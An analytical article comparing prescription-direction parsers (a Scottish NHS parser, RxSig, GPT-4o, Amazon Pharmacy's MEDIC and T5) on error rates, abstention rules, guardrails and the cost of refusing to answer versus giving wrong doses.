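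The prescriptions the parser failed to translate are not a random sample, but their link with flexible dosing is weaker than the two extremes of the table suggest. The parser handled respiratory drugs well although many of their directions were optional, and did badly on cytotoxics and immunosuppressants, where almost none were. Nobody measured flexibility in the untranslated prescriptions. Some of the difference between drug groups may also come from the choice of test directions. The team concentrated on common wordings, which would have helped less with drugs whose directions vary more.

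### A neural successor

Public Health Scotland has since developed a parser that combines an entity tagger with rules. Analysts trained the tagger on about 7,000 directions that two people had labeled separately, according to Public Health Scotland's *Training a new named entity recogniser model*. The parser handles some directions that the older grammar could not. For a direction that starts at two tablets twice a day and drops to one a day after a week, it returns two regimens, each with its own duration.

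The sample results in Public Health Scotland's *Parsing dose instructions* also include several misreadings:

| Direction | Output |
|---|---|
| "2 tabs twice daily increased to 2 tabs three times daily" during a flare-up of chest symptoms | 2 tablets, 5 times a day |
| "take two every 4-6hrs for pain" | 2, every 4 hours, as required |
| "to be applied tds-qds" (three to four times a day) | 3 times a day |
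| "take one in the morning and take two at night as directed" | 3, once a day, with no "as directed" flag |
| "4 caplets tid" (three times a day) | 4, 3 times a day, in the form "carpet" |

The first output amounts to ten tablets a day, but the prescriber wanted four, or six during a flare-up. The "carpet" probably comes from the spelling correction that runs before the tagger. Every row would count as a success in a coverage figure, and the output has no confidence field to warn the user. However, the parser can abstain on part of a direction. For "take 1 tablet for 3 weeks", it records the dose and duration but leaves the frequency blank, so a researcher can see exactly what is missing.

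The software is still an early version. On the page that hosts the code, *dose instruction parser*, Public Health Scotland recommends against using it yet, but also tells its own analysts how to run it under a standard procedure.

A simple check for leftover words might have caught the ten-tablet error. After the parser had extracted two doses and two frequencies, the words "increased to" would have remained, and they show that the second regimen replaces the first. doseminer once included such leftovers in its results. Its manual, *Extract Drug Dosages from Free-Text Prescriptions* (Selby, 2026), still describes a column of unextracted text "for debugging", but the release notes for *doseminer 0.2.0* record that an earlier update removed the column from the results. Another parser, RxSig, tests for leftover numbers.

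## RxSig and GPT-4o on heart-failure prescriptions

RxSig gives no daily dose when it cannot account for every number in a direction. Haaker, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure*, compared it with four other methods, including the language model GPT-4o. They tested the methods on 29,835 directions for heart-failure medicines from University of Utah Health. RxSig made fewer mistakes than GPT-4o but also gave fewer correct doses, so the results allow a rough estimate of how many correct doses it missed by abstaining.

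The medicines reduce deaths in patients whose hearts pump too weakly, provided clinicians raise the dose to a recommended level. Software that checks whether a patient has reached that level needs to know the daily dose.

### The leftover-number test

One of the study's authors, Kensaku Kawamoto, had developed RxSig earlier, mainly for opioid prescriptions. It is a rule-based parser with three steps:

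1. It normalizes the text by writing all numbers as digits, replacing variants such as "wk" with a standard form, and deleting text known to be irrelevant to the dose.
2. It extracts doses and frequencies with regular expressions, which are formulas for matching text. One of them turns "q2-3hr" into "every 2 to 3 hours".
3. It checks what is left. If any number other than a date remains, it marks the result as uncertain. Haaker and colleagues counted uncertain results as unparsed.

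For the instruction "take one tablet twice daily", the first step changes "one" to 1. The patterns then match a dose of one tablet and a frequency of twice daily, which makes two tablets a day. No number is left unmatched, so the reading passes.

Garcia-Agundez and colleagues quote a hydroxychloroquine direction that would probably fail RxSig's test. It prescribes one tablet on each of five named days and ends "take 2 tablets mon and fri only". If the patterns capture only the first instruction, the 2 remains in the text and RxSig abstains. Without the test, the program might return one tablet every day, or seven a week, when the prescriber wanted nine.

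The test can also reject clear directions. A heart-failure direction might include an instruction to skip a dose if systolic blood pressure is below 100. Unless a rule covers that phrase, the test will reject a simple reading because it leaves the 100 unused. The test will also pass a misreading that accounts for every number, such as the Scottish parser's ten tablets a day. It would pass a reading of "One daily except Sundays" that ignores the exception, because the exception contains no number.

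### Five methods on the same directions

The directions came from prescriptions written between January 2023 and May 2024. One researcher annotated them by hand, and a physician interpreted the unclear ones. The team removed 56 directions that were not in English and five that were ambiguous, but kept those with no daily dose, for which the correct response was to return nothing. The team adapted or trained the methods on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%. A reading counted as correct only if the dose, units and duration were right for every period of treatment in the direction.

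| Method | Approach | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxSig | Patterns and a leftover-number test | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose language model, prompted with examples | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Parsigs | Neural entity tagger | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sig2db | Medical-concept tagger with rules | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BiLSTM | Neural network that reads the text in both directions | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

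Precision is the share of extracted doses that are correct, so selective risk is one minus precision. Haaker and colleagues define sensitivity unusually, as the number of correct readings divided by the sum of correct readings and directions for which a method wrongly returned nothing. This leaves out misreadings, so a method can score 1.00 by nearly always giving an answer, as Sig2db did, even though about a third of its answers were wrong.

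The table's comparison is also a little unfair to the neural methods, because only RxSig had an abstention rule. The BiLSTM produced a percentage for every possible value of every field, and the researchers always took the highest, however low it was. A cut-off would have raised its precision but lowered its coverage. The researchers could also have prompted GPT-4o to indicate doubt, which they suggest for future work.

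### What RxSig's caution cost

On the test directions, RxSig extracted 6,845 doses correctly and 71 wrongly, while GPT-4o extracted 7,051 correctly and 179 wrongly. RxSig's counts match its tabulated precision of 0.99, but GPT-4o's counts give a precision of about 0.975 instead of the tabulated 0.96. The higher figure agrees better with the study's breakdowns by sex and by race and ethnicity, in which GPT-4o's precision is 0.97 or 0.98.

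RxSig's sensitivity doesn't quite fit the counts either. If GPT-4o missed almost nothing, at most about 7,265 test directions can have contained a daily dose, so RxSig's 6,845 correct readings would give it a sensitivity of at least 0.94. The results probably also contain a copying error, since Parsigs and Sig2db have identical precision in all six drug classes. These problems don't change the ranking of the two best methods, but small differences between the published rates deserve little weight.

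By the counts, RxSig's selective risk was 1.0% and GPT-4o's was 2.5%. RxSig gave up 206 correct readings to avoid 108 wrong ones, so it gave 314 fewer outputs in total. Suppose a person reviews every direction that has no output. Choosing RxSig then adds 314 reviews and removes 108 errors, apart from any the reviewer makes. In the terms of the cost rule, it is worthwhile when

C_r/C_e + h < 108/314 ≈ 0.34

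With a perfect reviewer, RxSig is the better choice if avoiding an error is worth more than about three reviews. Under the earlier illustrative weights, with an error equal to 200 reviews and a reviewer who is wrong 1% of the time, the extra reviews and the reviewer's mistakes would add up to the equivalent of about 940 reviews, against 21,600 for the errors avoided. The reviewer would have to get about a third of these directions wrong before the advantage disappeared, which could happen if many of them were contradictory and the reviewer guessed.

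GPT-4o has the higher F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, because F1 gives a wrong dose and a missing dose equal weight. Few clinical uses would justify weighting them equally. Haaker and colleagues prefer RxSig because they expect clinicians to look up a direction that the software marks as uncertain, but to rely on a wrong dose that carries no warning. The study did not test whether clinicians would behave this way.

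In a research database, there may be nobody to do the review. RxSig is then preferable if the harm from one wrong record is more than 1.9 times the benefit of one correct record (206/108). The missing records will also be unevenly spread across drug classes and between women and men. RxSig's sensitivity ranged from 0.96 for one drug class to 0.88 for mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, and was 0.92 for women and 0.95 for men.

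To match RxSig, an uncertainty signal added to GPT-4o would have to withhold 314 outputs, including 108 of the 179 errors. Withholding 314 outputs at random would catch about eight errors.

Speed and price matter less. GPT-4o took 210 minutes and cost $25, while RxSig took four minutes and cost nothing. The researchers timed each distinct wording only once, so GPT-4o cost about one cent per wording, less than the roughly three cents it costs a technician to type a direction. They also suggest storing GPT-4o's results so that repeated wordings cost nothing.

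### Half a tablet

GPT-4o interpreted "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day" as 25 mg a day, half the prescribed dose. It probably treated 50 mg as the strength of a whole tablet and halved it. Here, the amount in parentheses is the dose, so a whole tablet must contain 100 mg.

The mistake is easy to make because the words alone allow either reading. Prescribing software often puts the total dose in brackets after the number of tablets, but a prescriber typing by hand might put the tablet strength there. The prescription's product field gives the tablet strength, which shows which reading is correct. If the tablets contain 100 mg, half a tablet is 50 mg and the two parts of the direction agree. If they contain 50 mg, half a tablet is 25 mg.

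A guardrail could make that comparison automatically by multiplying the number of tablets by the tablet's strength and blocking any output that does not match the result. It would have blocked the 25 mg reading even if the language model had not flagged it as uncertain. The leftover-number test would be less useful, because a parser that misread the bracket would still have used both numbers.

The error matters in heart failure because 25 mg would make the patient look undertreated. A clinician who trusted the figure might raise a dose that was already twice as high as it appeared.

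### How far the result generalizes

The data came from one health system and covered drugs for one condition, mostly tablets with simple regimens. Results could be quite different for opioids, creams and steroid tapers. Kawamoto wrote RxSig and took part in the study, which is a possible source of bias, although he wrote it before the study and without its data. The researcher who adapted the methods also annotated the directions, so he had already seen the test directions. The team thinks he is unlikely to have remembered them among thousands of distinct wordings.

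Repetition may be a bigger problem. The 29,835 directions contained only 5,633 distinct wordings. Because the researchers split the directions at random, many common wordings must have appeared in both the training and test data. One misread wording can account for dozens of errors, so the 71 and 179 errors may represent far fewer separate failures, and a single new rule or a better prompt could change either total a lot.

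RxSig and GPT-4o did not differ significantly in overall performance (permutation test, P = 1.000). The test compared overall scores, in which RxSig's higher precision and GPT-4o's higher sensitivity partly cancel out, so it does not show that the two make wrong readings equally often.

GPT-4o is also out of date. OpenAI (2026) withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to software developers at the time. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Utah comparison using a newer model.

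Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test, in *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*. They ran eight openly available models on opioid addiction treatment records from five clinics and checked the results against 10,369 annotated records. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, returned a usable record for 93.4% of the records and got every field right in 93.0% of those. The error rates are not comparable with those from Utah because this task was harder. The models also had to find the date, quantity and refills in differently organized records.

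Coverage in that study is a poor measure of doubt, because records were lost when a model's output was unusable or could not be matched to the original, whether or not the prescription was hard to interpret. Coverage also depended heavily on the clinic. Qwen2.5-32B covered 96% of records at one clinic and 52% at another, where the newer Qwen3-32B covered 94%.

The models occasionally read a mass such as "250 g" as a count of 250 a day, so Fei and colleagues added checks on units and plausibility. They also filled in missing daily quantities with the usual value for the drug. Like the defaults in the British parsers, this raises coverage by giving an answer where abstaining may have been correct.

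### Rules first, then a language model

Haaker and colleagues propose two ways to combine the methods. In the first, RxSig processes every direction, GPT-4o processes those that RxSig cannot interpret, and a person reviews GPT-4o's output. The unreviewed outputs would keep RxSig's 1.0% error rate, and the reviewer would start from a draft instead of an empty field. *Automatic Posology Structuration* (2025) describes a similar hybrid for French prescriptions, in which a learned score determines which method is used.

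The usefulness of the drafts would depend on how accurate GPT-4o is on the directions that RxSig rejects, which the study does not report. If GPT-4o were right and wrong on the same directions as RxSig wherever RxSig gave an answer, 206 of its drafts would be right and 108 wrong, so a reviewer would have to correct about one in three. Based on the counts alone, the share of wrong drafts could be anywhere from 0% to 57%, depending on how much the two methods' errors overlap.

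A language model with an overall error rate of 2.5% could therefore be much less reliable on the difficult directions it would receive in this design. Reviewers who knew only the overall rate would probably trust its drafts too much.

### Accepting a reading when two parsers agree

The second proposal is to run both methods and treat a reading as reliable only if they agree. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong or has missed a dose, so the counts of errors and missed doses imply fewer than 300 reviews beyond those RxSig already requires. If preventing one error is worth 200 reviews and the reviewer is always right, exposing just two of RxSig's 71 errors would justify adding the second parser.

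The number it would actually expose depends on how often both methods fail on the same directions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two readers judging whether claims are true. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

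p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. Applying the formula to RxSig's 6,916 outputs, with error rates of 1.0% and 2.5%, gives about two shared errors if the methods fail independently. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between the answers of language models, it gives about 29. If GPT-4o failed wherever RxSig did, there would be 71. For each level of correlation, these figures are upper estimates of the errors that comparing the two outputs would miss, because the parsers can fail on the same direction but return different wrong doses, and that disagreement would still reveal the problem.

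Programmers have known about this difficulty for decades. One way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This depends on the versions failing independently, but Knight and Leveson found in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that theirs did not. Language models also tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

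In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, two models agreed on 257 of 321 medical exam questions and were right on 244 of those. That accuracy was not significantly higher than the stronger model's alone. Asking one model the same question repeatedly is cheaper but no safer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Prescription directions are much easier than those questions, so this error rate would not apply to them, but if a model always misreads a bracket, its repeated answers will agree and be wrong.

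RxSig and GPT-4o work so differently that their errors may overlap less than those of two language models. Their errors probably still overlap somewhat, since both systems had their lowest precision on mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists.

Any such system must also compare meaning rather than wording. In *From API to Action*, four language models extracted data from clinical trials. Their agreement was over 99% on yes-or-no items but 48.6% on complex descriptions, largely because they worded the same content differently. A pharmacy that treated "0.5 tab" and "half a tablet" as a disagreement would give staff a lot of unnecessary work.

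### When agreement is a guarantee

Agreement can sometimes guarantee a correct answer. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) give the example of a user who asks how many painkillers to take, and argue that "don't know" is better than a serious mistake. Their system considers every mapping from words to meanings that fits its training examples, and answers only if all of them give the same output. That answer is guaranteed to be correct if the true mapping is among them.

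Suppose the system has learned the meanings of "one tablet daily", "two tablets daily" and "one tablet twice daily", and treats "tablet" and "tablets" as the same word. It can then work out "two tablets twice daily" by subtracting the first example from the second and adding the third. Every mapping that fits the examples gives this result. If a new direction contains "nightly", which is in none of the examples, those mappings can give different results, so the system abstains.

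A program can't check every mapping separately, because there can be infinitely many. Khani and colleagues prove that it only needs to compare two, picked at random in a suitable way, because if any mappings in the set give different results, those two almost certainly will too. On a standard set of questions about American geography, their system made no errors and recovered the full meaning of 59% of the test questions. They suggest passing the rest to people.

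The guarantee holds only if the correct mapping is among those the system considers. The simplest form of the method ignores word order, so it treats "one in the morning and two at night" and "two in the morning and one at night" as identical. If the system were trained on the first, every mapping it considered would wrongly give the second the same meaning. Khani and colleagues used pairs of neighboring words to reduce this problem in their geography test, and got every answer right even though the data still broke their assumptions.

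RxSig and GPT-4o come with no such guarantee, because nobody chose them to represent all the plausible readings of a direction. Garcia-Agundez and colleagues give another example, in which the directions call for one tablet daily and then, in a second sentence, for one and a half. Two parsers that stop at the first instruction will agree on one tablet, although for hydroxychloroquine the second instruction is the right one. Adding more parsers that read only the directions would not reveal which instruction is right.

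A pharmacy could make a second parser more useful by designing it to interpret ambiguous directions differently from the first. When two instructions conflict, one parser could use the first instruction and the other the last. One could also treat a bracketed amount as the tablet's strength, and the other as the dose. For the contradictory direction, the first parser would then return one tablet and the second would return one and a half, so the software would send the direction to a person.

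## Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC and its stopping rules

Amazon Pharmacy's software for suggesting directions, MEDIC (short for "medication direction copilot"), consults a catalog of medicines as well as the prescription text, because comparing several readings of the text cannot supply a fact that the text leaves out. It shows technicians a suggested direction during data entry unless any of five guardrails applies. Pais and colleagues tested it on past prescriptions and then in the live pharmacy, where near misses involving directions fell by a third.

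### Three stages

MEDIC first rewrites the prescriber's text in plain English. It uses hundreds of rules, based on pharmacists' knowledge, to expand abbreviations, replace jargon and correct typing errors. For example, "1 tab po qd" might become "1 tablet by mouth every day".

DistilBERT then tags up to nine components: the verb, dose, route and frequency, plus five subdivisions of the auxiliary information. Pharmacy specialists labeled about 1,000 real directions to train the tagger, but its F1 score was only about 0.70, so the team generated 10,000 artificial directions. For each one, a program took the pattern of a real direction, such as verb, dose, route, frequency, and filled each slot with a random entry from a list. Some made no medical sense, but this didn't matter because the tagger only has to copy the prescriber's words.

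After this extra training, the tagger mislabeled six of 160,484 components in another 10,000 directions. The test was much easier than real work because the team had generated the test directions by the same method, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tagger handles unfamiliar wording.

In the last stage, MEDIC arranges the components in a fixed order and checks them against the catalog, which combines two US government databases with Amazon's own product data. For each medicine, the catalog records the strength and form, the components its directions need, and preferred values for some of those components, such as "chew" instead of "take".

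### What the catalog fills in

Before applying the guardrails, MEDIC checks the tagger's output for missing required components and adds any that the catalog has a value for. For example, "500 mg before procedure" has no verb or route, but if the product is an ordinary tablet, the catalog can supply "take" and "by mouth". A stricter system would abstain here, although the inference is usually harmless.

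The risk is that MEDIC fills a gap the same way whether the prescriber omitted the component or the tagger missed it. Suppose a prescriber wants a patient to dissolve a tablet under the tongue, although most patients swallow that medicine, and uses an abbreviation that the tagger misses. MEDIC then takes "by mouth" from the catalog and suggests a direction that is complete and fluent but wrong. No guardrail applies, because the catalog check covers only values that the tagger found. A test for leftover text, like RxSig's, could catch this error if it looked for unexplained words as well as numbers.

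### The five guardrails

MEDIC applies its guardrails in this order:

1. **Conflict with the catalog.** MEDIC stops if a component differs from the catalog's value, for example if the tagger extracts "apply" for a tablet. The metronidazole direction that called for 5 mL of a tablet would probably fail this check too, since MEDIC also compares dose forms.
2. **More than one value.** It stops if any component has two values, as in "one tablet in the morning and two before bedtime".
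3. **A dose without a verb.** "Two puffs twice daily" would fail if directions for that inhaler needed a verb and the catalog had none to supply.
4. **No frequency.** "Take one capsule by mouth" fails.
5. **A tablet or capsule without a dose.** The atenolol direction that said only "BID" fails.

The last two rules limit what Amazon lets MEDIC infer. Because the dose rule covers only tablets and capsules, MEDIC can still suggest directions for a cream when the prescriber gives no amount. But as Pais and colleagues describe the rules, none of them would stop a direction for an oral liquid with no dose, which is much more dangerous than a cream with no amount.

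Each rule also gives a clue about who should handle the direction next. A missing tablet dose, for instance, may require a call to the prescriber. The rule against multiple values is less informative because it stops both a clear morning-and-evening schedule, which a technician can type, and "twice a day once daily", which only the prescriber can settle. A conflict with the catalog is ambiguous too. Pais and colleagues treat it as a sign that the tagger has failed, but the prescriber may have made a mistake or deliberately chosen an unusual route. MEDIC leaves the suggestion field empty in all of these cases. Showing the technician which rule applied would take almost no effort and would save some time.

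### A weekly dose entered as a daily one

Pais and colleagues give the example of methotrexate capsules with the direction "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly". If the label reads "once daily", the patient takes seven times the intended dose. The overdose can cause pancytopenia, a severe shortage of blood cells, and can be fatal.

The guardrails would probably not stop a suggestion that contained this error. "Take 20 mg by mouth once daily" has one verb, one dose, one route and one frequency, so it passes the last four rules. The catalog check would stop it only if the catalog listed a frequency for methotrexate, and the catalog has values for only some components of each medicine. The same applies to a wrong number of tablets. The guardrails detect components that are missing, duplicated or inconsistent with the product, but they can miss a plausible wrong value.

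MEDIC has a separate flagging function for errors in data entry. Each time the technician types or edits the directions, it normalizes and tags both the prescriber's text and the technician's, standardizes the components with the help of the catalog, and compares them one by one. If any differ in meaning, the technician sees an alert. Whether this catches the methotrexate error depends on where the error began:

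| Source of the error | Guardrails on the suggestion | Flagging |
|---|---|---|
| The technician types "daily" instead of "weekly" | Do not apply to typed text | Raises an alert |
| A normalization rule turns an abbreviation for "weekly" into "daily" | Let it through | Finds no difference, because the same rule misreads the original again |
| The prescriber writes "daily" by mistake | Let it through | Finds no difference, because the label matches the prescription |

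The faulty normalization rule could even make flagging harmful. A technician who correctly typed "weekly" would see an alert because the software had misread the original as "daily". A check cannot detect errors in the early stages it shares with the system it is checking.

A catalog entry that allowed only weekly methotrexate would stop the suggestion in both cases that flagging misses. It would also stop suggestions for some correct prescriptions, because a few cancer treatments use daily courses. A few unnecessary reviews would be acceptable for a drug this dangerous.

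The example also helps explain why Amazon used a tagger. Mohsen Bayati, a Stanford professor who worked on MEDIC, says in the university's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* that training barely penalizes a language model for changing "weekly" to "daily". The two directions differ by only one word, and the training score does not reflect how that word affects the patient.

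### The test on 1,200 prescriptions

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a T5 text generator they had trained on 1.5 million pairs of raw and verified directions. Reviewers examined both systems' suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions and marked any suggestion that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used it. MEDIC made suggestions for about 80% of the prescriptions, and T5 made them for all 1,200.

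T5 produced 1.51 times as many near misses as MEDIC overall (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31), but 0.58 times as many on the prescriptions that MEDIC answered (0.33 to 0.92). T5 was therefore more accurate on the easier directions, and MEDIC did better overall because it declined the harder ones.

These two ratios show how T5's errors were distributed. Let MEDIC's near misses equal 1 unit. All of that unit comes from directions it answered, since a refusal cannot count as an error. T5 produced 1.51 units in total and 0.58 on the directions MEDIC answered, so the remaining 0.93 came from the directions MEDIC refused. About 62% of T5's near misses thus fell in a fifth of the prescriptions. Dividing by the size of each group gives T5's relative error rates:

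refused: 0.93 / 0.20 = 4.65

answered: 0.58 / 0.80 = 0.725

T5 was about 6.4 times as likely to make an error on a direction that MEDIC refused as on one it accepted. This figure is imprecise because Amazon rounded the 80% to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality. The true share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, so the ratio could be about 4 to 14, and uncertainty in the two near-miss ratios widens that range further. Even at the low end, simple rules about missing and conflicting components picked out directions on which a far more flexible model was more likely to err. T5's own confidence scores were too high on these directions to identify them.

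Amazon also kept the number of near misses confidential, but the confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. If two counts a and b are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is about √(1/a + 1/b). The interval around 1.51 then implies about 40 near misses for MEDIC and 60 for T5, and the interval around 0.58 also implies about 40 for MEDIC.

| Directions | MEDIC's near misses | T5's near misses |
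|---|---|---|
| Answered by MEDIC (about 960) | 40 (4%) | 23 (2%) |
| Refused by MEDIC (about 240) | No suggestions | 37 (15%) |
| All 1,200 | 40 | 60 |

These are estimates, and the true counts would be lower if the systems tended to fail on the same directions. They still suggest that MEDIC's selective risk was a few percent, so technicians could not safely accept its suggestions without checking them.

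MEDIC's overall advantage over T5 was also not demonstrated for the most dangerous errors. The two systems did not differ significantly in near misses involving dose or frequency. Pharmacists rated very few of either system's near misses as clinically severe, and that difference was not significant either (P = 0.58). A sample of 1,200 is too small to rule out an important difference in errors this rare.

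### The cost of refusing

The comparison counts each refusal as zero errors, but a technician must then enter the direction and may get it wrong. MEDIC's advantage over T5 is 0.51 units, or about 20 near misses, and would disappear if technicians made that many errors on the refused directions. That would be an error rate of about 8%, or 55% of T5's rate on the same directions. Most technicians could probably stay below that rate when the wording is merely awkward, but they may exceed it when the dose is missing and they guess instead of asking.

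The statistical margin is also small. At the lower end of the confidence interval, T5 produced only 1.03 times as many near misses as MEDIC, and a single technician's error would erase the difference. The test measures the quality of the software's suggestions, not of the prescriptions a pharmacy would produce with them, since technicians would notice and reject some of T5's bad suggestions.

Guardrails also block correct answers. By the estimates above, T5 would have been right on about 200 of the 240 directions that MEDIC refused, or five to six for every one it got wrong. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) makes the same point about a system that reads photographed prescriptions. That system is designed to treat a wrong dose or frequency as worse than an omission, because a user who gets no reading still has the paper prescription.

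At the wages and typing speed that Zheng and colleagues reported, entering the extra 240 directions costs about $7, while correcting 37 defective prescriptions would cost more than $200. Refusing would still cost less even if these directions took ten times as long to type as usual, provided that technicians entered most of them correctly.

### T5 inside MEDIC's guardrails

The results suggest that Amazon might do better than either system by running MEDIC's tagger and guardrails first, then letting T5 write the suggestion only when no guardrail applied. This would produce 0.58 units of near misses, 42% fewer than MEDIC and 62% fewer than T5 alone. Comparing this combination with MEDIC is also fairer than comparing MEDIC with unrestricted T5. The combination and MEDIC would leave the same directions to technicians, so technicians' errors on them would not affect the result.

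Both models would be fast enough, since MEDIC takes about 0.2 seconds per direction and T5 about one second. A lack of training data might be an obstacle. MEDIC needed about 1,000 labeled directions, but T5 needed 1.5 million verified pairs, which a small pharmacy would not have.

With this combination, T5 could also add a dose that the prescriber did not write, a risk that the tagger avoids. The guardrails would not detect the added dose because they check the components that the tagger extracts, before T5 runs. The flagging function could detect it by comparing T5's suggestion with the original before the technician sees it. Pais and colleagues did not test this arrangement, although they suggest using newer language models to clean up the input or help assemble the direction before the guardrails run.

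### Results in the live pharmacy

Amazon next deployed MEDIC in its pharmacy, replacing an older system that combined rules with machine learning. The main measure, the rate of near misses involving directions, fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). The fall is misprinted as 3% in a US government patient-safety website's summary of the paper by Pais and colleagues.

Coverage rose by 18.3%, so the fall in near misses did not come from abstaining more often. Technicians accepted 28.5% more of the suggestions they saw, and the share of accepted suggestions that they edited fell by 44.3%. If these are relative changes, the share of prescriptions entered using a suggestion rose by about half (1.183 × 1.285 ≈ 1.52). Amazon did not publish the rates themselves, so the near-miss rate could have fallen from 3% to 2% or from 0.3% to 0.2%.

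This was a before-and-after study, with no group of technicians using the old system at the same time. Changes in staff, training or the mix of prescriptions could therefore explain part of the fall, and the confidence interval does not account for them. The team also introduced the suggestions and the flagging together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The team could have addressed the first problem by randomly assigning prescriptions to the old or new system during the same weeks, and the second by turning on flagging for only some prescriptions.

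MEDIC also changed during the trial. A case went into a queue for specialists if a technician rejected or heavily edited a suggestion, or if an accepted suggestion led to a near miss. The specialists used these cases to correct the catalog or retrain the tagger. Directions for which MEDIC withheld a suggestion did not enter the queue automatically. Neither did wrong suggestions that both the technician and the pharmacist accepted, which were the errors the team most needed to find.

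A more serious doubt is that the near-miss rate can fall either because staff make fewer errors or because pharmacists catch fewer. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 entries are wrong and pharmacists catch 27, so three errors reach patients. If errors fall to 20 and pharmacists still catch 90%, near misses fall to 18 and two errors reach patients. If errors stay at 30 but pharmacists, reassured by tidy machine-written text, catch only 60% of them, near misses also fall to 18, but 12 errors reach patients.

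A real improvement is the more likely explanation, since alerts about mismatched doses let technicians correct their own slips directly. Automation bias would also produce the rise in accepted suggestions and the fall in edits, so neither settles the question. An independent check of a random sample of verified prescriptions, before and after the change, would have settled it. Bayati calls near misses a proxy for errors. Chen and Pais go further in their July 2025 conference talk, *Gen AI Applications in Amazon Pharmacy*, and call the result a 33% reduction in medication direction errors.

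### How well flagging worked

Pais and colleagues tested the flagging function on 795 past near misses. It caught 95.1% of them and missed about 39. It did well on doses, routes and frequencies but worse on verbs and dose forms, mainly because the catalog was incomplete.

All 795 entries were wrong, so the test could not measure false alarms. A program that flagged every entry would have scored 100%. The test also contained only errors that pharmacists had already caught, and those may be easier to detect than the ones that reached patients.

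Flagging was less effective in the live pharmacy, though Pais and colleagues do not say by how much. They cite staff behavior, technical limits and poor data as reasons. The alerts appear while the technician is typing, so technicians make many corrections before there is a finished entry to count, which makes live performance hard to measure.

### Who ran the study, and what it left out

Amazon had a commercial interest in the result. The researchers were from Amazon, Stanford and the University of Washington, and one of them, Vin Gupta, is Amazon Pharmacy's chief medical officer, according to Fierce Healthcare's *How Amazon Pharmacy is using AI to deliver medications faster*. To its credit, the team published the finding that T5 was more accurate on the directions MEDIC answered. That the team withheld error rates matters more than who its members work for, because without those rates another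 pharmacy cannot work out whether MEDIC's cut-off suits its own costs.

The 1,200 test prescriptions also excluded multi-line directions, which are rare at Amazon but more prone to error. Leaving them out probably helped T5 more than MEDIC, because T5 would have produced output for all of them, while MEDIC's rule against multiple values would have stopped most. The exclusion matters more for hospitals and specialist clinics, which may prescribe many more tapers and changing doses.

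### Later reports

Amazon has since described changes to the system but has published no new error rates for directions. In May 2025, its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), published an account that is reprinted in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Going beyond AI assistants*. The account mentions statistical models that estimate a final confidence for the output. In principle, a confidence score could catch a wrong frequency that passes all five guardrails, but the account does not report how well the scores are calibrated or what happens when they are low.

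According to the same article, the flagging module now "flags or corrects errors". Correction would be riskier than an alert if the software had misread the original. In the methotrexate example, the software could replace a technician's correct "weekly" with "daily".

Amazon's software also seems to handle some directions that the 2024 guardrails would probably have stopped. AWS's *Pharmacy in the Cloud* shows "1 tab PO 8am and 1 tab PO 8pm" becoming "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice daily at 8 am and 8 pm". Merging the two parts is safe here because the doses are equal, but it would lose part of the instruction if the evening dose were two tablets.

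Most of the other figures concern speed. AWS's *Amazon Pharmacy Improved Prescription Processing Time by 90% with Gen AI* gives no comparable figure for safety. Amazon says a pharmacist still reviews every prescription, because prescribers make mistakes that the software cannot detect, such as entering a volume in the strength field.

CVS Health (2026), a much larger chain with about 9,000 pharmacies, has since adopted openly available language models to interpret directions, including conditional doses that its older rules could not process. The company says pharmacists keep the final authority, but its announcement does not include an error rate or how often the software declines to answer.

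## Generative models that answer every direction

T5, the text generator that Amazon compared with MEDIC, wrote a direction for each of the 1,200 test prescriptions, including those on which MEDIC stopped. Pais and colleagues gave the same prescriptions to Claude 2.1, a general-purpose chat model from Anthropic, and also tried it, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro on a short set of example directions. These results are for 2023 models, now about three years old.

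Amazon's confidentiality rules kept real prescriptions out of the paper, so the team wrote realistic substitutes to illustrate the failures. These examples show the kinds of errors the models made, but not how often they made them.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | What the 2023 models did |
|---|---|
| Dropping a stated detail | T5 left out details such as the frequency, the route or the type of medicine |
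| Supplying a missing detail by default | All three chat models added "by mouth" to one direction and assumed an injection into muscle in another; in two more, they wrongly implied a tablet or capsule |
| Changing the dose or frequency | Claude 2.1 added an extra insulin dose at bedtime |
| Inventing a direction | T5 turned one incomplete input into an unrelated direction; all three chat models fabricated or misread the dose for the same input |

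A dropped detail is probably the easiest error for a technician to miss, because the remaining text still reads as a complete direction. An invented direction is easier to notice if the technician looks at the original.

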